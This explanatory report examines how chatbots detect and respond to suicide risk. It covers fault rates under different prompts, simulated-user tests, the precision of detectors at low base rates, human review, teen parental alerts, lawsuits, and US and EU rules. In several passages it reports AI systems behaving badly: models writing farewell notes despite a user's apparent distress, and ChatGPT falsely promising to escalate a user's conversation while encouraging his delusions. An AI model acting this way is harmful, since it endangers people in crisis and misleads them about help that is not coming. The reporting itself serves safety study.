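The baseline prompt asked for a kind, clear and helpful reply. A second prompt added labels for the post. For 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a classifier assigned the labels, which indicated themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden, as well as possible high risk. For the other two collections, the label indicated that human annotators had flagged the post for self-harm.

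A third prompt contained guidance developed with clinicians. The model had to grade the post silently as "crisis", "elevated" or "standard" and follow the instructions for that level. For a crisis, it had to express concern, acknowledge the writer's distress, give emergency and crisis line numbers, encourage contact with a trusted person and ask whether the writer was safe. The paper calls this condition "guidance-only", although the model still had to classify the post. A fourth prompt combined the labels with the guidance for the matching level.

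GPT-5 nano checked every reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking signs of risk or giving inaccurate information. The table shows what percentage of replies to the r/SuicideWatch posts had at least one fault.

| Model | Baseline | Labels | Guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
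| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The labels significantly increased the share of faulty replies for four models and reduced it for none. With the labels, Llama refused or deflected on 1.2% of posts, down from 12.9%, but more of its replies had faults. Suppressing refusal by altering two models' internal activations did not make their replies reliably safer either.

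The second prompt included an instruction not to mention the labels explicitly, which may have made them less useful by discouraging the models from naming the risk. Results on the other two collections were also mixed. Among the self-harm posts in one of them, labels reduced MedGemma's share of faulty replies from 46% to 26% but raised Gemma's from 44% to 65%.

Guidance significantly improved performance in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the guidance resembles the marking scheme. It included instructions to address the risk, correct phone numbers and a length of about 150 words for crisis replies, which left few opportunities for mistakes. The result shows that these models could follow a good protocol, but not that people in distress would find the replies better.

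One of the two exceptions shows that recognition still matters. On 243 posts from X, Gemini's share of faulty replies stayed at about 17% with guidance alone, but fell to 2% when the prompt also stated that annotators had flagged the post for self-harm. Gemini had probably graded many of these posts "standard", a level at which the guidance told it not to raise suicide unless the post called for it. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots' ratings agreed adequately with clinical benchmarks at the extremes of risk but failed at intermediate levels. A protocol that depends on a model's own grading will have the same weakness.

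### Crisis lines and what comes with them

A reply can include the right phone number and still do harm. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of dozens of models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions.

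Most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes and creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies recommended support but still supplied the requested material. These replies would pass a checklist whose only criterion was mentioning a crisis line.

Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that". The models may therefore be failing to recognise a crisis, failing to decide on the right response, or both. Asking each model in a separate question whether the user seemed to be in danger would help show which. Axios gives no rates, so it is unclear how much the models have improved or how large the remaining problem is.

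ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, is supposed to display an alert directing people at high risk to a crisis line. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it with invented cases and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but not in some higher-risk ones, including cases where users described specific plans.

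A system that alerts in a lower-risk case but not in a higher-risk one has ranked the two in the wrong order, so OpenAI can't fix the problem just by lowering the alert threshold. A lower threshold would catch the higher-risk case only by adding more alerts for people at less risk. Becker's Behavioral Health doesn't give the alert rate. It reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies, but that figure covers medical emergencies in general.

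When a disclosure is explicit, current chatbots almost always suggest outside help in their first reply. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, and the first reply referred the user to outside help in 99.7% of them. This is consistent with the DistressBench result, because every script opened with an explicit disclosure and any recommendation to contact someone counted as a referral.

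The scripted user then declined help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

Giving up sooner isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked once the user had changed the subject. Nearly all the chatbots neglected to find out why the person didn't want help, and only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what stood in the way. Someone who says no because a previous call went badly needs a different answer from someone worried about the cost.

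### Simulated users

These experiments simulated crises, so nobody in them was in danger while using the chatbot. Researchers use simulation because they can't ethically put suicidal people in front of a chatbot to test whether it fails them, and because simulation lets them give every model the same message.

Tests that use invented messages, such as those written by clinicians, still record real chatbot replies, including whether a model leaves out a crisis line. They can't measure how often real users send such messages, or whether anyone who receives a number calls it. Invented users may also express themselves more clearly than real ones, which would make the models look better than they are.

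Each way of simulating a user has its own weakness. DistressBench fixes the user's messages in advance, so they can't respond to the model's replies. Nepal and colleagues used the same refusals in every conversation, although real people soften, explain or change their minds. Goel and colleagues used real posts, but most were written to other people on social media. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic with anonymised patterns from real chats, which OpenAI and Anthropic supplied without sharing the chats themselves.

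Many tests also use a model's programming interface, without the instructions and alerts that a company may add to its app. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public products instead. Gemma 3 played six characters in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Configurations of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 12 to 17 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. A good result for a general-purpose chatbot therefore doesn't apply to a companion app.

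### Model judges

DistressBench needed verdicts on about 7,000 criteria for 25 models, three times over, far more than clinicians could provide. Model judges make tests of this size possible, but their errors affect every score.

Model judges are most reliable when they only have to check whether something is present. The DistressBench panel's kappa with the clinicians was 0.85 on crisis resources but 0.49 on identification. The gap that DistressBench reports stayed similar when the researchers changed the judges. A second panel, which shared no models with the first, gave a gap of 37.3%. On the replies that the clinicians had also labelled, the gap was 38.0% by the clinicians' majority verdict and 38.6% by the panel's.

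The evidence for other judges is weaker. GPT-4o mini judged the replies in *Between Help and Harm*, and its scores were within one point of an expert's 84% of the time, while the two experts were that close to each other 95% of the time. GPT-4o mini was also one of the models under test, but its own replies had the lowest average score, so it can't have favoured them much. Liao and colleagues had six experts assess the definitions in their scoring guide, but this doesn't show that their judge, GPT-5.4, applied the definitions correctly.

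Even when judges agree with clinicians on each criterion, total scores can still favour longer replies, as they tended to on DistressBench. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the models as a group, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may overcorrect, because a reply needs more words to include the steps clinicians want. The recognition-action gap varied little with length, from 36.5% for the shortest quarter of replies to 33.7% for the longest.

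### Clinicians who disagree

The hardest objection to answer is that clinicians disagree about what makes a good reply. The three who checked the DistressBench panel agreed, on average, on 90% of the resource criteria but only 75% of the identification criteria. Some accepted a reply that acted on the danger without naming it, and the instructions didn't specify whether that was enough. The same clinicians' agreement was barely better than chance when they rated whether individual replies were safe (kappa of about 0.03) and whether they would send those replies (about 0.05).

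This limits what a total score can mean, but it casts less doubt on the recognition-action gap. The action part of the gap depends on resource criteria, on which the clinicians agreed well. The recognition part is less certain, but the gap was between 37.5% and 39.6% whichever clinician's labels the researchers used.

The low scores for de-escalation are more open to dispute. DistressBench rewards practical steps to reduce distress. The crisis instructions in *Risk and Refusal*, which clinicians also helped to write, forbid coping exercises and problem-solving because the reply is meant to be short and direct the person to human help. A model that fully followed those instructions would probably lose many of DistressBench's de-escalation points, and a 747-word reply would be about five times as long as the instructions allow. Testing the guided models on DistressBench would help show how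 much of the median model's 46% reflects poor replies and how much reflects different standards for a good reply.

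## Running a risk detector on millions of users

Tests of suicide detection usually include many texts that show risk, because researchers can't measure a detector's sensitivity well from only a few. Suicidal planning is rare among users of a public chatbot, so a detector that looks accurate in a test can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93% would have about the same overall accuracy on the Reddit posts as ChatGPT had in March 2023. A third of those posts (165 of 496) were labelled as showing risk. On average, the detector would correctly flag 148.5 of them and wrongly flag 23.2 of the other 331, so 86.5% of its flags would be right.

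Suppose the same detector checks a million chatbot users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. It finds 1,350 of them. It also flags 7% of the other 998,500 people, which adds about 69,900 false alarms. Only 1.9% of the people it flags are at risk.

If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

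When *b* is tiny, (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*) is almost equal to 1 − *c*, so precision depends mainly on how often the detector flags people who aren't at risk. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift precision only from 1.9% to 2.1%, while raising the specificity to 99% would lift it to 11.9%.

| Per million users | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 93% | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | Sensitivity 50%, specificity 99.95% |
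|---|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 | 750 |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 150 | 750 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 69,895 | 9,985 | 499 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.9% | 11.9% | 60.0% |

The last column shows what might happen if a company set a much stricter cut-off. Most flags would be correct, but half of the people at risk would get no response.

These figures treat each user as a single case, but a real system may check every message. It can then wrongly flag many users even if its specificity per message is high. For example, if it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm that week.

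Even a correct flag is not a prediction that the person will later attempt suicide.

### Why the response should set the threshold

If a flag only makes a chatbot display a helpline, a wrongly flagged person loses a few seconds. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, from December 2025, describes a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with ways to reach human support. The classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Some novelists will see a banner they don't need, but that inconvenience is small compared with the benefit of reaching someone who describes their own plans as a character's.

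A flag that sends police to someone's home could frighten a person who was only writing a short story, and that person might never confide in a chatbot again.

Let *B* be the benefit of responding to someone at risk, and *C* the harm of responding to someone who isn't. If *p* is the precision, responding does more good than harm on average when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that showing a helpline to someone at risk does 1,000 times as much good as an unnecessary banner does harm. A precision of 0.1% is then enough for the banners to do more good than harm, and even the weakest detector in the table easily exceeds that. If a mistaken police visit does a fifth as much harm as a justified one does good, precision has to exceed 17%, which a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity doesn't reach. These ratios are invented, but any realistic ones would require much higher precision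 for police visits than for banners.

Alerting a parent is harder to judge, because the parent might respond gently or might be the reason the teenager is distressed. Even showing a helpline number has a drawback, since someone who sees it after every gloomy song lyric may stop noticing it.

A company can set different thresholds for different actions. It could show the user a helpline at a low level of suspicion and require much stronger evidence before telling anyone else.

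### How many users are at risk?

The base rate of 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about that share of ChatGPT's users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

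NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) multiplied the 0.15% by 900 million weekly users to get 1.35 million people a week. This figure gives a sense of scale, but it combines a 2025 rate with a later user count. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users' behaviour changed.

OpenAI also had to use some form of detection to produce the estimate. A detector with a specificity of 99.85% would flag 0.15% of users even if none of them were at risk. If *q* is the share of users flagged, the true base rate is

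*b* = (*q* − (1 − *c*)) / (*s* − (1 − *c*))

With *q* at 0.15%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, only 0.06% of users would really be at risk. With a sensitivity of 50% and no false alarms, 0.30% would be. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity behind its estimate, or explain whether the company corrected for errors. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges the problem, compares the task to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives in order to find a useful share of the cases.

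A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a precision of about 5% at the lower of these base rates and 21% at the higher one, so most of its flags would be wrong at either rate.

The 0.15% figure also leaves out anyone who only hinted at suicide or never mentioned it to ChatGPT. It estimates how many users make explicit statements, and the number in danger could be quite different.

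### What the improvement figures measure

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied the prevalence estimates, compared the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80% across several areas of mental health. For suicide and self-harm, it estimates that such responses fell by 65% in real use.

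A percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad replies remain. OpenAI did give absolute rates for a test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which an automated grader judged 77% of the August model's replies and 91% of the October model's to be acceptable. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the error rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the standard for an acceptable reply is also debatable.

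The same post reported reliability above 95% in a set of challenging long conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. If that means the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since the new rate can't exceed 100%.

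The May test was evidently much harder than the October one. It used conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually, as when an ordinary request takes on a different meaning after earlier signs of distress. So 95% reliability on one company-designed test is poor evidence of reliability in another kind of conversation, and outsiders can't judge which test is closer to real use.

### What happens after a flag

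Detecting risk usually changes the conversation first. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines and refuse requests for harmful information. In 2025, it also began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI could switch a chat with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, which it had found to apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

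Since May 2026, a warning sign in one chat can also affect how ChatGPT responds in later ones. A separate model writes short factual notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Without such a note, ChatGPT might give a routine answer to a question that seems harmless in a new conversation.

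In OpenAI's evaluation of more than 4,000 summaries, the average score was 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make later replies needlessly guarded, or leave out the fact that made the situation dangerous.

Other people may learn of the crisis too. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. Adults can choose someone to be notified through a feature that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes in detail:

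1. The user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If an automated system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation.
4. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a brief notification by email, text message or in the app.

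The notification gives the general reason for concern but does not quote the chat. It encourages the contact to check in and links to advice on difficult conversations. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, which could be too slow for someone in immediate danger.

ChatGPT's crisis feature reduces the harm of false alarms because users choose whether to enrol and who will be alerted. But it can only help people who set it up in advance and whose contact has accepted. NPR's reporter had trouble finding the feature in September 2026, and someone in crisis may find the setup challenging (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*).

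Anthropic's public documents mostly describe help offered to the user. The options in its *Crisis helpline support in Claude* are helplines and a digital safety plan, which is a short personal plan for getting through suicidal moments. Anthropic also has internal procedures for assessing how specific and imminent the danger is when a concern reaches the company in other ways, such as a report from another user. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* commits its chatbot, Pi, to acknowledging a user's distress, referring them to local services and interrupting conversations that could encourage suicide.

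Flagged cases could also be referred to the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that human reviewers examine conversations where users appear to be planning to harm others. In 2025, however, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

Users can't rely on what a chatbot tells them about these steps. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks asked it to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. A suicidal person who got the same promise might wait for help that nobody was sending.

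### How much human review can add

Human review can greatly improve precision. The detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity is right in 11.9% of the cases it flags. If a reviewer then judges each flagged conversation with 90% sensitivity and 93% specificity, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, about 63% of the cases the reviewer confirms will be real. However, the two stages together will find only 81% of the people at risk. In practice the gain in precision would be smaller, because a message that misleads a detector will often mislead a person too.

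On a service with 900 million weekly users, that detector would flag about 10 million people a week. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 850,000 hours a week, or about 21,000 full-time reviewers.

OpenAI describes its team as small. For Trusted Contact, the team only has to review users who have enrolled, so the comparison exaggerates its burden. But extending human review to everyone would require either a far larger team or a much stricter detector, which would miss more people. A very small team that had to search through millions of messages could not keep up, according to the summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

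### Missing alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 that includes new parental notifications about eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, and it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

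ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play and, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), generally didn't give instructions that would facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It was worse at recognising when a teenager needed outside help. After the launch, it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted.

The parental alerts did worse. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that one of the two alerts concerned suicide and self-harm and the other disordered eating. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers also had conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and none of these conversations triggered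 an alert.

The rate of two alerts out of 251 does not measure the system's sensitivity, because a message can justify showing a helpline without justifying a call to a parent, and several messages in one conversation may need only one alert. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more troubling, because the testers discussed suicidal thoughts explicitly.

OpenAI's main objection is that the testers didn't wait long enough. It checks parents' identities to avoid linking a teenager to the wrong adult, which can take several hours. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that once accounts are linked, it has committed to notifying parents within an hour of detecting a risk. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and produced no alerts. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, maintained in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts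 had been linked for longer than the activation period.

Three hours might not be enough if linking takes "several hours", so the delay could explain some of the failures. It could also explain why alerts arrived only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, since those accounts have probably had more time to finish linking. The Youth AI Safety Institute instead takes this pattern to mean that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, waiting several days without using them, and then starting the same conversations.

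If alerts do depend on a user's history, there is a statistical reason. Suppose that 5% of users with earlier warning signs are at risk, instead of 0.15%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, 83% of the flags in that group would be right. Waiting for a history therefore spares many parents a false alarm. But if a teenager discloses a plan in their first conversation, the parents get no alert, even though they linked their accounts and would reasonably expect one.

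OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. That doesn't settle the question of crisis referrals either, because the extra hotlines could go to people who aren't at risk while ChatGPT still misses a quarter of the teenagers who need one. The share of clinically reviewed crises in which the hotline appeared would have been more useful. The models in DistressBench often left out crisis resources too.

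The teen protections may also fail to start. In repeated tests over many days, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13. OpenAI uses several signals to predict age, and it told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that some added protection applies in the meantime. The delay may keep adults from being misclassified, but until the account switches, a 13-year-old gets weaker protections than the teen version provides.

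The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, but it retains control over its findings. A joint test in which OpenAI confirmed when each account became active would be more informative than the evidence either side has now.

### Missed crises and unwanted attention

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months. According to NPR, her parents, best friend and therapist had not known how distressed she was, and the therapist did not know she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

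In such a case, a detector that only displays a helpline adds almost nothing. Holly Wilcox, director of the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to others. Nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have told someone else without the chatbot, or whether she would have told ChatGPT if it could have contacted her family.

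False alarms do a different kind of harm. A teenager who asks for help with an essay about *Romeo and Juliet* might have to persuade a worried parent that nothing is wrong. A woman whose message about her late brother leads to a police visit may feel that her grief has been treated as an emergency. If detectors make more mistakes about some groups' writing, as the depression models did with Black Americans' posts, those groups will get more unwanted attention or miss out on help more often.

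Monitoring also intrudes on people whom the detector judges correctly. Someone may want to talk about suicidal thoughts without a stranger reading the conversation. The Pulitzer Center summary describes a member of OpenAI's team who felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. If a company records the flag, it creates new health information about the user, which hackers could steal or a court could demand. Deleting safety summaries after a limited time reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

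Some users will disclose less if a chatbot alerts their relatives. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people at risk would tell a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts if it only showed them a helpline, and that it detects 900 of them. If it starts alerting relatives and 30% of the 1,000 stop disclosing, it detects only 630. An alert would then have to help about 43% more often than a helpline to help the same number of people. The 300 people who stopped disclosing would also lose any comfort the conversation had given them.

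The 30% figure needs testing, and the true figure probably depends on who gets the alert. People may object much less to alerting a friend they nominated than to alerting the police. A trial could offer different notification options to randomly chosen groups of users and measure how many enrol and how many later disclose suicidal thoughts.

### Whether detection should be compulsory

The first argument for requiring detection is that people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts whether or not anyone has prepared for it. A company that waits for an explicit request for help will miss people who never make one. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for Virginia's legislature, adds that voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed to prevent harm. It concludes that AI companies haven't shown enough commitment to confirming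 on their own that their products are safe.

A common rule would also protect careful companies. Without one, a company that interrupts upsetting conversations might lose users to a competitor that lets them continue.

Opponents of a legal duty to detect crises can argue that if a law punishes companies for missed crises but not for false alarms, they are safest flagging as many people as possible. That is tolerable if a flag only leads to the user being shown a helpline, but it would do serious harm if every flag led to a call to parents or police. A duty to detect would also require companies to scan private conversations, including those of users who would refuse if asked.

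Companies also cannot monitor conversations with open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Strict monitoring of the main chatbots could push some of the people most worried about exposure towards systems with no safeguards.

JCOTS finds little scientific evidence that particular design features generally cause emotional harm, but it considers the observable risks serious enough to justify legislation. Its case for action therefore rests partly on the harm that could occur while legislators wait. It recommends that they review the effects of any law they pass, which makes sense because nobody has measured the policy's benefits yet.

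Much of the disagreement disappears once it's clear what companies must do when a detector flags someone. A duty to show crisis resources is easy to defend even if only 2% of flags are correct. A general duty to notify other people would need much better evidence that detectors are precise enough and that notifications help. Requiring companies to publish their detectors' sensitivity and specificity would be useful under either policy, and wouldn't require them to flag any more users.

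### State laws and crisis protocols

In the United States, states have taken the lead in regulating chatbots. JCOTS counts almost 100 chatbot bills introduced in more than 30 states in 2026, and by the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot legislation. Ten of the bills that passed had specific provisions for minors. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety protections, so several states concentrated on minors. Virginia sent two bills to JCOTS for study instead of passing them.

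Two earlier laws require crisis protocols. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide-related content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The California law also requires operators to publish details of the protocol and to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

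Neither law requires an operator to contact relatives or the police. The response that each law does require is therefore workable even when many alarms are false.

From July 2027, California will also require each operator to report annually how many crisis referrals it made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a company could double it by lowering its detector's threshold without reaching many more people at risk. A low number could mean that there were few crises or that the detector missed many. Regulators would learn more from a sample of conversations that clinicians had labelled independently.

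Both laws apply to companion chatbots, which they define mainly by features such as sustaining a relationship with the user. Whether the laws also cover a particular general-purpose chatbot may be disputed. JCOTS argues that the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots isn't meaningful for policy, since people use both for companionship and the risks come from the underlying technology and design.

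### Medical device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Intended use depends largely on the maker's stated purpose, so a program sold as a treatment for depression would normally qualify, while a general-purpose chatbot normally wouldn't, even if millions of people use it as a therapist. In its protocol, for example, Anthropic states that Claude is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition.

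When an FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the agency had authorised none. In August 2026, NPR still described general-purpose chatbots as unregulated as health technology. It is less clear how the FDA's definition of a device applies to a classifier built solely to detect suicidal thoughts. If the FDA treated one as a device, the maker might have to provide evidence of its accuracy before using it. Companies can currently use such detectors without showing an outside body how often they are wrong.

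### The lawsuits

Bereaved families have also sued OpenAI, which faced five wrongful death lawsuits as of November 2025, according to JCOTS. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts had emerged.

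These cases may test what a company owes to someone its system has flagged. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that no one intervened. If a court decided that a flag gives a company knowledge of the danger, companies would have a reason to act on flags more often. They might also have a reason to detect less, unless the law required detection.

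A ruling would need to account for precision. If 2% of automated flags are correct, a single flag is weak evidence that a company knew someone was suicidal. Hundreds of flags on one account are far stronger evidence, unless the same harmless habit, such as writing crime fiction, triggered them all.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition, including a ban on its use in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, inferring emotion from the content of written text doesn't count, but inferring it from how someone types does, because typing rhythm is biometric.

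These rules therefore don't cover a model that reads "I can't go on" and flags suicide risk. They apparently don't cover an employer's program that labels staff emails as angry or sad either, though other laws may restrict it. Whether they cover a voice assistant depends on what it analyses. It uses biometric data if it analyses a trembling voice, but probably doesn't if it transcribes the speech and judges only the words, even though it might reach the same conclusion about the same person.

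European privacy law makes it harder to scan users' text for suicide risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs explicit consent or another specific justification to process information about someone's health, including their mental health. One justification is protecting a person's life, but it applies only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. Most people typing to a chatbot can give or refuse consent, so a company would usually need another legal basis to scan every conversation for suicidal thoughts.
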